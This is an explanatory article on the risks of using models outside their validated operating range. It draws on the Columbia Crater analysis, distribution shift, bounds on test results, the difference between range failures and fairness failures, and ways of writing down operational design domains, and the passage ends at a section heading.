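# Safety risks of AI models used outside their validated operating range

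## What a validated operating range is, and why good behaviour inside it does not carry over

An AI model is a program that turns inputs, such as an image or a patient's record, into outputs, such as a label, a forecast or a recommendation. People test a model before relying on it, but each test covers only certain conditions and uses. The *validated operating range* is the set of conditions and purposes for which there is test evidence that the model performs acceptably. A model can meet its specification throughout that range and still cause harm when used outside it. This problem arises in medicine, aviation, road transport, banking and weather forecasting, and now with general-purpose language models. It predates machine learning, and one of its best-documented cases involves a formula from the 1960s.

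### The Crater model and the loss of Columbia

On 16 January 2003, about 82 seconds after the space shuttle Columbia lifted off, a block of insulating foam broke away from the external fuel tank and struck the left wing. Over the following weekend, analysts at Boeing, a NASA contractor, estimated the damage with a modelling tool called Crater. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (CAIB), engineers on the Apollo programme wrote the original equation in 1966 to estimate the pits that micrometeoroids make, and others modified it between 1979 and 1985 to cover the heat-resistant tiles on the shuttle's underside. The equation calculates how deep a projectile will penetrate a tile from the projectile's length, diameter, density and speed and the tile's strength and density. Crater was normally used on the day of a launch to judge whether ice falling off the tank would threaten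 the tiles.

Crater was based on a narrow set of tests, which engineers ran with ice in 1978 and with foam in 1979 and 1999. No projectile was larger than three cubic inches, and the targets were single tiles, whereas the shuttle carried them in groups. Nobody tested larger projectiles because nobody believed one could hit the shuttle. The figures below come from CAIB.

| Property | Tested or validated limits | The foam strike, as analysed | Inside the limits? |
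|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | up to 3 cubic inches | about 1,200 cubic inches | no |
| Diameter | 0.4 to 2.0 inches | 6 inches | no |
| Tile material | LI-900 | LI-900 and LI-2200 | partly |
| Length divided by diameter | 1 to 20 | 3.3 | yes |
| Density | 1 to 3 pounds per cubic foot | 2.4 pounds per cubic foot | yes |
| Speed | up to 810 feet per second | about 700 feet per second | yes |

So in speed, density and shape the strike was unremarkable. In volume it was 400 times too large.

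Crater predicted a hole deeper than the tile was thick. If correct, this meant that hot gas might burn through the aluminium airframe during re-entry. The engineers discounted the result because the equation does not account for the denser, stronger layer at the bottom of each tile, and because Crater had predicted deeper holes than the projectiles made in calibration tests, which led engineers to regard it as a "conservative" tool.

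The second ground was that Crater had erred on the safe side in tests. It had, but those tests used small projectiles. CAIB wrote, "When used outside its validated limits, Crater's precision is unknown." So nobody could say whether its prediction for this block of foam was too high or too low. In a passage reprinted by the news site Spaceflight Now, the board wrote that the team had assumed "without theoretical or experimental validation" that the debris would stop at the denser layer.

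Something similar happened with the reinforced carbon panels on the wing's leading edge. The analysts had a separate, Crater-like formula for these panels, which engineers had calibrated in 1984 with small pieces of ice. It indicated that an impact at more than 15 degrees would penetrate a panel. In one strike scenario the foam hit the panels at 21 degrees, but the analysts judged that this would be all right because foam is less dense than ice. The foam had breached the leading edge, which was the physical cause of the loss, according to the board's summary as published by Spaceflight Now. Columbia broke up during re-entry on 1 February, and its seven crew members died.

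Crater alone does not explain the accident. It predicted alarming damage to the tiles, but the fatal hole was elsewhere. CAIB also criticised much of how managers handled the engineers' worries, and found that the assumptions behind the analysis never reached the managers in full. Blattnig, Luckring and colleagues, in *NASA Standard for Models and Simulations*, give that finding as one of the reasons for the modelling standard that NASA issued in 2008. Still, the true claim that Crater errs on the safe side became unsupported when the case changed, and the people relying on it were trained engineers who knew how big the foam was.

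### Validation and distribution shift

A *well-behaved model* is one that meets its specification inside its validated operating range. *Out-of-range use* means using a model on inputs, in a setting or for a purpose outside that range. By these definitions, Crater was well-behaved, but its use in January 2003 was out of range.

Even within NASA, "validation" has more than one meaning, as Blattnig and colleagues show by comparing the agency's documents. For systems engineers, validation is proof that a product accomplishes its intended purpose, and it ends in a yes or a no. For people who build models and simulations, it means testing how well a model represents the real world, which generally does not produce a yes or a no. The modellers' sense fits AI better because evidence builds up for some conditions and stays thin for others, so calling a model "validated" is incomplete without saying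 what it is validated for.

The range can also be smaller than the designers intended. Designers may specify the operating conditions they are building for (an *operational design domain*) and still have little evidence about some of them. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a traffic-sign detector for European cars. A rare European sign is within the intended conditions, unlike a Chinese sign, but the model may never have learned it if it appears in only a handful of training images.

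Much of the technical literature uses a narrower concept, *distribution shift*, which is a difference between the data used to test a model and the data it receives in use. If x is the input and y is the outcome the model should predict, then P(x) is how often each kind of input occurs, P(y) is how often each outcome occurs, and P(y|x) is how likely an outcome is given an input.

Under *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes while the relation between inputs and outcomes, P(y|x), stays the same. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night.

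Under *label shift*, outcomes become more or less frequent (P(y) changes), while the inputs that go with each outcome keep the same distribution (P(x|y)). Wiesbrock (2026) illustrates this with invented numbers in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*. A classifier recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester correctly measures its accuracy as 94% on a sample of 900 cats and 100 dogs. Another correctly measures its accuracy as 86% on a sample of 100 cats and 900 dogs. At the actual German ratio of about four cats to three dogs, its accuracy would be 90.7%.

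*Concept shift* is a change in P(y|x), so that the same input now goes with a different outcome. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) describes it for traffic lights controlled by a neural network that receives the number of vehicles in each lane. The count at a junction may exactly match one from training, yet the traffic develops quite differently over the next few minutes because the wider traffic pattern has changed. Operators can't detect this from the inputs alone and have to wait to see how the traffic develops.

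Real changes rarely fit neatly into these categories. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) notes that researchers have criticised the assumption of pure covariate shift or pure label shift as insufficient for common tasks. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) mentions a frequent problem in medical imaging, where developers train a system on data from a university hospital and another hospital then uses it on military veterans or people from rural areas. Presumably some diseases are more common at the second hospital and its images look different too.

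### Four ways out of the range

The term "distribution shift" describes the data but not how a model came to be outside its validated range. The cause matters in practice because different people are in a position to notice different causes.

*Unfamiliar inputs* are the most obvious cause. Examples are the Chinese traffic sign and fog thicker than the designers had planned for. The National Academies add that many systems work in "open worlds", where things such as new types of vehicle or new diseases appear even under the conditions the designers specified.

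*Gradual change in the world* is harder to spot. Traffic grows and users start to want different things, while the model stays the same. No single day looks unusual, so nothing prompts anyone to ask whether the old test results still apply.

*A new purpose* can take a model out of its range without any shift in the data. Suppose a hospital tests a model that sorts X-rays by urgency, with a radiologist eventually reading every image. Later, to save time, the hospital lets a low score count as a reason not to read the image. The images and scores are the same, and P(x), P(y) and P(y|x) have not changed. But a mistake that used to delay a diagnosis by some hours now leaves the image unread. Similarly, the formula for Columbia's carbon panels was meant to help designers decide how thick a panel must be to withstand ice, but analysts used it to judge whether a panel had survived foam.

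A model can also leave its validated range because of *a changed surrounding system or user*. Hodge and colleagues mention cameras that start to produce blurred images, and a software module that assumes Celsius when the rest of the system works in Fahrenheit. The National Academies report that the success rate of a learned robot grasp drops drastically when the shape of the gripper changes. An example of a changed user comes from January 2003, when Boeing was completing a transfer of its Crater work from California to Houston. The engineer who ran the analysis had formal training and a certificate, but he had used the program only twice before and had reservations about using it on this piece of foam. He did not consult the more experienced group in California. A model's performance in practice depends partly on the judgement of the people who read its output, and transferring the software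 does not transfer that judgement.

The four can occur together. A new user applied Crater to an unfamiliar projectile and for a new purpose, since nobody had used it during a mission in orbit before.

### What a clean test result proves

Suppose a model goes through 3,000 test cases without a single failure. How bad could it still be? Let q be the true probability of failure on a case. If the cases are independent, the probability of a clean run is (1 − q)^3000. The 95% upper bound on q is the value at which a clean run would have had only a 5% chance:

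(1 − q)^3000 = 0.05, which gives q ≈ 0.001, or 0.1%.

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the bound after n cases without a failure is roughly 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes its use in drug safety, where it gives an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that no patient in the trials experienced.

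The calculation assumes that q is the same for the test cases and future cases. This holds if the future cases come from the same source, in the same proportions. Bishop and Povyakalo (2017), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, discuss this requirement for systems that shut down nuclear reactors. At Sizewell B, a British power station, engineers tested the software on 5,000 simulated emergencies to support a claim of at most one failure in a thousand. The first assumption listed in IEC 61508, the international standard for such tests, is that the test data have the same distribution as the demands in operation.

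How closely conditions must match to count as "the same" is open to argument. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) use fixed slices of operation. One example is a self-driving car running a particular software version in a city, on a dry day, at a junction with traffic lights, at 10 to 15 metres per second. Changing only the speed band makes it a different slice. Salako and Muhammad grant that successive decisions may depend on each other even within a slice, so independence is an approximation at best.

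Now suppose that 5% of the cases in real use lie outside the range, that the 3,000 test cases fairly represent the other 95%, and that nobody knows anything about how the model does on the 5%. The failure rate over all cases is a weighted average of the two rates. For the cases inside the range the test gives a bound of 0.1%. For the cases outside it there is no bound except the trivial one, 100%. So the bound for all cases is

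0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 100% ≈ 5.1%.

This bound is about fifty times the figure on the test report, and nearly all of it comes from cases that the test never covered. More testing of the same kind would barely help, since going from 3,000 clean cases to 30,000 lowers the bound only from 5.1% to 5.0%. Testing in the neglected region would help far more. Under Bishop and Povyakalo's formula, 60 clean cases that fairly represent the 5% would lower the overall bound to about 0.25%. However, testers can draw representative cases only if they have some idea of what that region contains.

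Test results can stop applying when a rare kind of demand becomes common, even if nothing new appears. In a worked example by Bishop and Povyakalo, a system passes 3,000 tests without a failure. The tests cover five classes of demand, but only six tests (0.2%) come from one of those classes. If real demands follow the same proportions, the upper bound on the probability of failure is 0.1%. If the rare class grows to 10.2% of real demands, the bound rises to 4%. With 300 more failure-free tests of that class, it would have risen to only about 0.2%.

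The 5.1% figure is an upper bound rather than an estimate. The model may well perform well outside its range, and the true rate could be close to zero. Something is probably known about most new cases, and that knowledge lowers the bound, but it has to come from somewhere other than the original test. Theoretical results on how far error can grow usually limit the error in a new setting to the error in the old one plus a measure of the shift between them. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) develops this form of result for noisy labels. Measuring the shift takes data from the new setting, including outcomes as well as inputs if the relation between the two may have changed.

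### Why a learned model answers anyway

The danger is greater because models usually still produce an output outside their validated range. Crater is an equation, so it gives a number for any foam size entered. Most learned models do the same with their inputs. A typical classifier assigns a probability to each label on a fixed list and then, as Wiesbrock explains, outputs the most probable one. The probabilities must add up to 100%. If the labels are the ten digits and the picture shows a shoe, the classifier still divides the full 100% among the digits and outputs one of them.

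Researchers have built models that estimate their own uncertainty. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) gives a simple example of a model that learned a wave-shaped curve from data covering a limited interval. Outside that interval its predictions are wrong, but its estimated uncertainty grows, which could warn a user. Valdenegro-Toro writes that most models in practical use lack this ability, and that it is inconsistent in those that have it. He gives the example of a network trained on handwritten digits and then shown pictures of clothing. He estimated its uncertainty with a standard method, which runs the network repeatedly with random parts switched off and measures how much the answers vary. The estimated uncertainty was still very low for some of the clothes.

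The National Academies' explanation is that a network learns only the features its training task requires. One system for telling bears from dogs relied heavily on snow in the background, which had evidently worked well enough on its training pictures. If a new kind of object differs from familiar ones only in a respect that never varied in training, the network has no feature that registers the difference. It therefore represents the new object as a familiar one and assigns the same confidence it would have assigned to the familiar one.

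## How to tell an out-of-range failure from a fairness or bias problem

An out-of-range failure can also be a case of bias, but the two problems show up in different tests and usually need different remedies, and a model can have either without the other. They are easy to confuse because the harm from an out-of-range failure often falls on a recognisable group, such as children or the patients of a rural hospital.

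### Two different comparisons

In a *fairness test*, the tester calculates an error rate, or some other measure of the model's performance, for each group of people and looks at the difference, or *disparity*, between groups. In a *range test*, the tester uses the same measure to check whether the model performs worse under the conditions of use than under the conditions in which it was validated.

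Take *sensitivity*, the share of true cases that a model finds. Let s(g, c) be its sensitivity for group g under conditions c, where v stands for the conditions of validation and u for the conditions of use. For two groups, A and B, the disparity under conditions c is

D(c) = s(A, c) − s(B, c),

and the loss that group g suffers when the model moves from v to u is

L(g) = s(g, v) − s(g, u).

Putting these together gives

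D(u) − D(v) = L(B) − L(A).

Moving a model to new conditions changes the disparity between groups only if performance drops more for one group than for the other. If it drops equally for both, even by a large amount, the fairness test gives the same result as before. If it drops for neither, the range test finds no failure, but any disparity present at validation remains.

A fairness test can compare more than sensitivity. *Equalized odds* requires the groups to have the same sensitivity and the same rate of false alarms. *Demographic parity* requires the model to flag the same share of each group. *Predictive parity* requires flags to be right equally often in each group. When conditions change, some of these criteria can fail while others still hold. Suppose 10% of each group is ill, and the model flags 90% of the ill people and 10% of the healthy ones. It then flags 18% of each group,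 half of the flags are right, and all three criteria hold. Now suppose the disease doubles in group A, to 20%, but the data from ill people and from healthy people look the same as before. Equalized odds still holds, but demographic parity fails because the model flags 26% of group A and 18% of group B, and predictive parity fails because flags are right 69% of the time in group A and 50% of the time in group B.

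Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, prove that if equalized odds holds before a shift of this kind, it always holds afterward. They also prove that demographic parity is lost if the model predicts better than chance, unless the changes in the two groups offset each other.

A fairness test result therefore has its own validated range. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* warned that real shifts are rarely pure, and that even equalized odds can fail when the appearance of ill and healthy people changes too. *FairBED* (2026), a paper on choosing which data to collect for a fair model, says that "fairness, like accuracy, is an extrapolation" outside the contexts that an assessment covered.

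Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, describe two models whose fairness changed on new groups of patients. They trained the first to recognise skin conditions on 12,024 cases from a remote dermatology service in two US states. The largest gap in accuracy between age groups was 1.05% on other cases from the same service and 12.86% on 1,843 cases from Colombia. The second model predicted which intensive-care patients would stay longer than three days. They trained it on patients in general units and tested it on patients in cardiac units. It under-served patients aged 45 to 64 in the general units and over-served them in the cardiac units, a change that the size of the largest gap between age groups would not reveal, because it was about 7% in both.

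### Three worked cases

The numbers in these cases are invented. In the first, a sepsis alarm detects 90% of cases in each of two ethnic groups of adults. The hospital then installs it on a children's ward, where it detects 50% of cases in each group. The disparity between the groups is zero on both occasions. But if 200 children develop sepsis, the alarm misses 100 of them, when the hospital would have expected 20 based on the validation figure.

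A drop like this is medically plausible. According to *Progress in sepsis prediction models*, normal vital signs depend on a child's age and children's immune responses follow a different course from adults', so children often need separately designed models. *Be-SNAP*, the Belgian national plan on sepsis, reports that NEWS, a common early-warning score, performs significantly worse in children and older adults.

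Medical imaging provides better evidence. Laborie, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging*, reviewed 20 studies that applied adult-trained models to children without adapting the models. All but two reported worse performance. Sensitivity for lung nodules fell from 68–100% in adults to 26–68% in children, and children aged two or under had the worst results across all kinds of task. There is little doubt that performance drops in children, but the size of the drop is uncertain because most of the studies used small or highly selected sets of patients, and some shared patients.

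Children are also a group, and comparing them with adults gives a disparity of 40 percentage points. But the alarm's validation data contain no children, so nobody could have made this comparison from them, and a test that compares ethnic groups won't reveal the problem however carefully the hospital runs it.

The opposite case is a model inside its range that finds 95% of cases in group A and 85% in group B. The groups have equal numbers of cases, and the specification demands 90% overall, which the model meets exactly. Of 1,000 cases in each group, it misses 50 in group A and 150 in group B. A range test finds nothing wrong, because the model does in use just what it did at validation. (As with Wiesbrock's cats and dogs, the overall figure depends on the mix. If 80% of the cases came from group B it would be 87%, and the model would fail its specification.)

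The 10-point gap is real, but it isn't enough to identify the cause. Suppose the model finds every severe case and 80% of mild cases in both groups. If three quarters of the cases in group A are severe but only one quarter of those in group B are, the model will find 95% of cases in group A and 85% in group B. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, show that even the best possible predictor will generally perform differently across groups when the groups differ in their characteristics or in how common the outcome is. They conclude that equal performance is an unreliable measure of fairness. The gap still matters, because the model misses three times as large a share of cases in group B, but the right remedy depends on the cause.

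In the last case there is too little evidence to say anything. The validation data contain 1,000 true cases from group A, of which the model finds 900, and 10 from group B, of which it finds 9. Sensitivity is 90% in both groups and the measured disparity is zero. For group B, the lower end of the 95% interval is the sensitivity p at which a model would have only a 2.5% chance of finding 9 or more out of 10:

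10p⁹(1 − p) + p¹⁰ = 0.025, which gives p ≈ 0.555.

The upper end is about 99.7%, the value at which there would be a 2.5% chance of finding 9 or fewer. So the interval for group B runs from about 55% to 99.7%, while the same calculation for group A gives about 88% to 92%. The model may be slightly better for group B or about 35 points worse.

There is too little evidence about Group B to show either a disparity or a loss of performance, so the group is barely inside the validated range. To estimate a sensitivity of 90% to within about 5 points, the testers would need roughly 140 true cases from the group, and even a representative sample won't supply them if the group is small. Suresh and Guttag (2019) describe a similar problem with training in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*. They note that a group that makes up 5% of the population is likely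 to get a less robust model even if the sample mirrors the population exactly.

Fairness figures can be unstable with larger samples too. *From Fragile to Certified* (2025) describes an experiment repeated 10,000 times on a credit dataset. Each repetition drew 1,000 records, trained a classifier and compared its fairness on those records with its fairness on the full dataset. The fairness measures were highly sensitive to which records were sampled.

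### Bias inside the intended use

In the second case, the test results at least showed the disparity. A model can also have a bias that its own test data cannot show, because it predicts the wrong outcome. A well-known example comes from *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019), which examined a commercial algorithm that US health systems use to choose patients for programmes offering extra help to people with complex health needs. At the hospital in the study, a risk score above the 97th percentile automatically marked a patient for enrolment, and a score above the 55th prompted doctors to consider enrolling the patient.

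The developers had trained the algorithm to predict the cost of a patient's care in the following year. It did this well for both Black and White patients. In the top 5% of scores, care cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

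This happens because the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year on average. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including barriers to care for poor patients, lower trust in the health system and doctors' attitudes. An algorithm that predicts costs accurately will therefore underestimate Black patients' needs. Leaving race out of the algorithm's inputs didn't prevent this.

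To measure the effect on enrolment, the researchers simulated an algorithm without the bias. They replaced healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients above the 97th percentile from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Wider test coverage alone would not have fixed this bias. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its national dataset of 3,695,943 patients and found the same bias. At equal risk scores, Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. Data from more hospitals, more patients or more Black patients would have helped the developers estimate cost better, but the bias did not come from errors in estimating cost. The researchers and the manufacturer kept the same data and training process but changed the *label*, the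 outcome that a model learns to predict, from cost to an index combining cost and health. This reduced the excess to 7,758 conditions, a drop of 84%.

The researchers also trained new predictors on the hospital's own data. When they used total cost as the label, 14.1% of the highest-risk patients were Black, compared with 26.7% when they used the number of active chronic conditions. Yet the two predictors performed fairly similarly on conventional measures. The patients ranked highest by the cost predictor accounted for 16.5% of all costs, compared with 12.1% for those ranked highest by the chronic-conditions predictor.

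Health systems used the algorithm as its manufacturer intended, to choose patients for these programmes, and the patients were of the kind the manufacturer had planned for. There is some case for calling the failure out-of-range, because the evidence for the algorithm was about predicting costs and health systems used it to identify need. The Society of Actuaries, for example, had compared ten widely used algorithms, including this one, by how well they predicted costs. But at every hospital in the country, the algorithm would have passed a range test that used cost as its outcome.

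### Should range and fairness be one subject?

EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety agency, sorts its expectations for AI into four themes and puts operating range and fairness under different ones. Under AI assurance, it expects evidence that a system works safely and reliably "within its declared operational domain". Fairness and non-discrimination fall under ethics and societal acceptance. But EASA advises authorities to consider the themes together rather than as separate checklists, and it puts the representativeness of data under assurance.

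Much of the fairness literature defines bias more broadly. Suresh and Guttag distinguish six sources of harm and call all of them bias. The algorithm Obermeyer studied is an example of what they call *measurement bias*, which arises from poor stand-ins for the thing one wants to predict. *Deployment bias* is a mismatch between the problem a model is meant to solve and the way people use it. Their example is a tool for predicting whether someone will commit a crime, which courts have also used to help decide the length of sentences. This new purpose makes the use out-of-range, but it also counts as bias under their definition, which doesn't mention groups.

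Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, describe a *portability trap*, in which designers reuse a solution built for one social context without seeing that it may mislead or do harm in another. They see fairness as a property of a social system, such as a court or an employer, that software can't have on its own. If an employer's screening tool wrongly lets a candidate through, the employer holds an unnecessary interview, but if a tool wrongly rates a defendant as dangerous, that person may stay in jail. The errors that matter most therefore differ between the two settings, and a fairness criterion that suits one may not suit the other. Two courts may also differ too much for a tool built for one to work in the other.

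Selbst and colleagues also argue that treating a new context as a distribution shift isn't enough, because a change in the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes can't capture every difference between two social settings. A model might therefore pass every statistical check for shift and still be wrong for its new setting. The earlier example of the hospital that stopped having radiologists read low-scoring X-rays is consistent with this, since the hospital changed how it used the model while the data stayed the same.

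OCAD University's *Trust Meter Technical Specification* (2026), a non-binding guidance document, is the clearest recent statement of the unified view. It is about *outliers*, people whose data lie outside or at the edge of the examples a model learned from. It treats unreliable decisions about them as *statistical discrimination* because members of marginalised groups are more likely to be outliers. For example, a disabled job applicant may have gaps in their employment history, and a model that does well on ordinary histories can have an excellent average score while misjudging this applicant. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) goes further and defines fairness itself as stability under changes, including shifts in the mix of groups a model is used on.

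Someone who favours separate treatment can reply that many out-of-range failures have nothing to do with groups. Fog, a blurred camera and an oversized block of foam endanger anyone present. Equality is also the wrong goal for such failures. The sepsis alarm performs the same for both groups of children, and making it worse for adults could close the gap between adults and children. The children need an alarm that works, and a safety requirement addresses that need directly.

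Critics of treating the two problems separately reply that the people outside a validated range are often those whom developers left out of the data. The usual safety remedy, which is to stop using the model on cases outside its range, may leave these people with a slower service or none. If the hospital removes an unreliable alarm from the children's ward, staff no longer rely on it, but children have no automatic alarm while adults still do. Separate teams can also easily overlook a group with only 10 test cases, because the fairness team sees equal percentages for the two groups and the safety team sees a good overall figure.

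In practice the positions are closer than they look. OCAD University recommends dealing with outliers by detecting unusual inputs, sending them to human reviewers and documenting the limits of the data, as a safety engineer would. It also distinguishes outliers from biased attitudes towards a group. The remaining dispute is mainly about how to classify the failure, which matters because discrimination involves people's rights as well as a product's performance. The EU's AI Act covers both in one provision, under which providers must look for biases that may affect health and safety or lead to discrimination. The three worked cases support measuring out-of-range failure and bias separately, since neither measurement can replace the other, and giving both sets of results to the same people, since either set can look fine on its own.

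### Finding the cause and choosing a remedy

The first step is to check whether the cases that went wrong were inside the validated range, in both purpose and conditions. This requires only the validation records and an account of what people used the model for. It comes first because the existing fairness figures don't apply to cases outside that range.

If they were outside the validated range, the next step is to collect cases with known outcomes from the new setting and calculate the loss for each group. Similar losses in all groups point to a range failure alone, while unequal losses mean that the move has also created or changed a disparity. To find out what changed, Schrouff and colleagues draw a causal diagram. In dermatology, for example, age and sex affect which disease a person has, and all three affect the image. They then test whether each part of the diagram differs between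 the two settings, after reweighting the data so that the part's causes match. Their Colombian patients were somewhat older, three of the 27 diagnostic categories differed in frequency even after this adjustment, and the images differed too, so correcting for only one kind of shift would not have been enough. These tests need a small dataset from the new setting, and their reliability depends on the accuracy of the diagram.

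If the cases were inside the validated range, the tester should count the true cases in each group before comparing percentages. If a group's confidence interval is as wide as 55% to 100%, the tester can conclude only that more cases are needed.

If there are enough cases and the gap is clear, the next step is to check whether the groups have different kinds of case. Pfohl and colleagues reweight the whole population so that its characteristics match those of one group, then compare the model's performance on that group and on the reweighted population. If the difference disappears, the mix of cases explains it. They tested this on US census data. When the model predicted income, differences between racial and ethnic groups came largely from the mix of characteristics. When it predicted who had public health insurance, the mix generally didn't explain the differences, and adding a person's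 group to the model's inputs improved predictions for nearly all groups. Pfohl and colleagues point out that a bad model that ignores group membership can also pass this check, so a disappearing gap doesn't show that the model is as good as it could be.

The last check is on the label, and it is worth doing even when the tester has found no problems in the earlier checks, as would have happened with the cost algorithm. The tester compares the model's scores with an outcome closer to what people care about, such as illness instead of spending, and looks for differences in that outcome between groups with the same score.

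| Finding | Remedy | What goes wrong with a different remedy |
|---|---|---|
| All groups lose about equally in a new setting | Stop or restrict use there until there is evidence from that setting; retrain if necessary | Equalising the groups changes nothing, because they are already equal |
| Groups lose unequally in a new setting | Find out which parts of the data shifted, then adapt the model and test both accuracy and disparity again | Restoring the old average can leave one group far behind |
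| Too few true cases in one group | Collect more cases from that group, and treat it as unvalidated until then | Adjusting the model to the 10 cases mostly fits it to chance |
| A gap inside the range that the mix of cases explains | Improve the model or the measurements for the harder cases | Different alarm thresholds may equalise sensitivity, but at the price of more false alarms or more missed cases |
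| A gap inside the range that the mix of cases does not explain | Look for missing information, thin training data or a relation that differs between groups | Declaring one group out of range hides the gap and takes the model away from that group |
| No gap on the label, but a gap on a better outcome | Change the label | More data with the same label reproduces the bias |

Suresh and Guttag use a story about two colleagues to illustrate the risk of copying a remedy. An engineer finds that her smile detector misses more smiles on women's faces than on men's. Its training data included too few women, so the detector improves when she collects more pictures of them. Her co-worker has a model that rates job candidates and rarely recommends women, so he collects more data on women too. Nothing changes, because the model learned from human assessors' ratings and the new records contain the same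 kind of ratings.

Adding a human reviewer, the standard safeguard for doubtful cases, doesn't reliably correct a bad label either. In Obermeyer's study, doctors helped decide who joined the programme, and 19.2% of the patients who enrolled were Black. That share would have been 18.3% if patients with similar scores had been chosen at random, and 26.9% if the programme had chosen those with the worst predicted health at each score level.

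## How to write down the range a model is validated for

Nobody can check whether a failure happened inside the validated range unless someone has written the range down. Several industries have ways of doing this, and they differ in what they record.

### What different industries write down

In road transport, engineers write an *operational design domain* (ODD), a list of the operating conditions they designed a system for. The definition comes from SAE J3016, the standard that sets out the levels of driving automation, and covers limits on environment, place and time of day, and features that the road or traffic must or must not have. ISO 34503, from 2023, adds a table format that sorts conditions into scenery (such as lanes and junctions), environment (such as weather and radio connections) and dynamic elements (other road users and the vehicle itself). Each row includes or excludes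 a value. The table is easy to read, but it records what the designers intended and doesn't show what anybody has tested.

In aviation, EASA splits the idea in two. Its concept paper on machine learning uses *operational domain* for the conditions of the whole system and keeps *ODD* for those of the machine-learning part, so a carmaker's ODD corresponds to EASA's operational domain. EASA's reason is that a system-level description isn't detailed enough for choosing training data. (EASA has since put a proposed third issue of the paper out for comment, which extends the guidance to more kinds of AI and to more automated systems.)

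*Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) applies the split to an experimental system whose neural networks advise pilots on avoiding collisions. The operational domain has 37 attributes, including an altitude of 10,000 to 66,000 feet. For the network that gives vertical advice, only the difference in altitude between the two aircraft matters. Its ODD has 16 attributes and limits that difference to 10,000 feet either way. This limit follows from the task, because the system looks 60 seconds ahead, and two aircraft approaching each other vertically at 5,000 feet per minute each will close 10,000 feet in that time.

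The railway version is DIN DKE SPEC 99004, a German specification from 2025. According to *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues, 2026), it applies the road concept to AI systems on the railway, sets out the steps of an ODD's lifecycle and lists ten purposes for having one. One purpose is to work out which sensors or data people need to detect that the system has left its ODD. This is a useful addition because whoever sets a limit then has to consider how anyone would notice a breach. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues give the simple example of a camera that inspects welds, for which experts set limits on brightness, rotation (30 degrees either way) and how far the part may shift in the picture (5 millimetres).

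Chemists who predict a substance's toxicity from its structure state an *applicability domain*, which is one of the principles OECD member countries agreed for such models in 2004. They usually calculate it from the training data. One common rule measures a new compound's distance from the centre of the training compounds, called its *leverage*, and flags the compound if this is more than three times the average. The rule gives an answer for every compound, which a written list of conditions may not. However, it shows only that a compound resembles the training data, and two nearly identical molecules can differ greatly in toxicity. The applicability domain also doesn't record how the prediction will be used.

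Medical modelling starts with that last question. Under ASME V&V 40, a 2018 American standard for computer models of medical devices, developers define a *context of use*, a statement of the model's role in answering a particular question. They then judge how much the decision will depend on the model and how bad a wrong decision would be, which together determine how much evidence the model needs. The hospital's new way of using its X-ray scores would count as a new context of use. However, a context of use need not include numerical limits.

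A full statement of the range needs a purpose, limits on the conditions and a way to compare new cases with the tested ones.

### A drone camera that looks for people

Suppose a rescue service plans to use a drone camera and a detection model to find missing people in open country. The first line of the document states the model's purpose, which is to mark possible people in the video for an operator to check. It also says that searchers might not return to ground the drone has covered. Using the same model to check that a landing site is empty would be a different purpose, even over the same field in the same light, because the drone could land on a person the model missed.

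The written range should also list the conditions the model is validated for. For cameras that help aircraft land, Torens and Gupta's *Assurance Strategies for Safe AI Operation* suggests altitude, light, rain, snow, fog and a *geofence*, which is a boundary on the map. Each condition needs a number, a unit and a way to measure it, because two people can easily disagree about whether the light is "good".

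| Condition | Limits | Five levels | How the crew knows the value in flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height above ground | 10 to 60 metres | steps of 10 metres | laser altimeter |
| Camera angle below the horizontal | 15 to 90 degrees | steps of 15 degrees | camera mount |
| Light | 1 to 100,000 lux | each ten times the last | light sensor |
| Visibility | 1 to 11 kilometres | steps of 2 kilometres | weather station |
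| Speed over ground | 0 to 15 metres per second | steps of 3 metres per second | satellite positioning |
| Share of the person's body hidden | 0 to 50% | steps of 10 points | unknown |

How fine should the levels be? Wiesbrock suggests dividing the conditions until the model probably fails equally often everywhere within a class, though he concedes that hardly anyone can do this systematically. Ground cover is a category without a natural scale, so the team simply restricts it to grass and farmland. (Many of the conditions that matter for a language model are of this kind.)

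The document then lists what it excludes, in this case snow, forest, open water and any flight above 30 metres in less than 100 lux. The last exclusion combines two conditions, so it doesn't fit into a table with one row per condition and needs its own sentence. Werner and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their own format, which can represent only the union of all permitted ranges.

Finally, each limit has a reference to the tests that support it, along with the model version, the number of people in view and the number missed. If nobody has tested the model at 50 to 60 metres, that level is part of the design but not of the validated range.

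### Why separate limits overstate coverage

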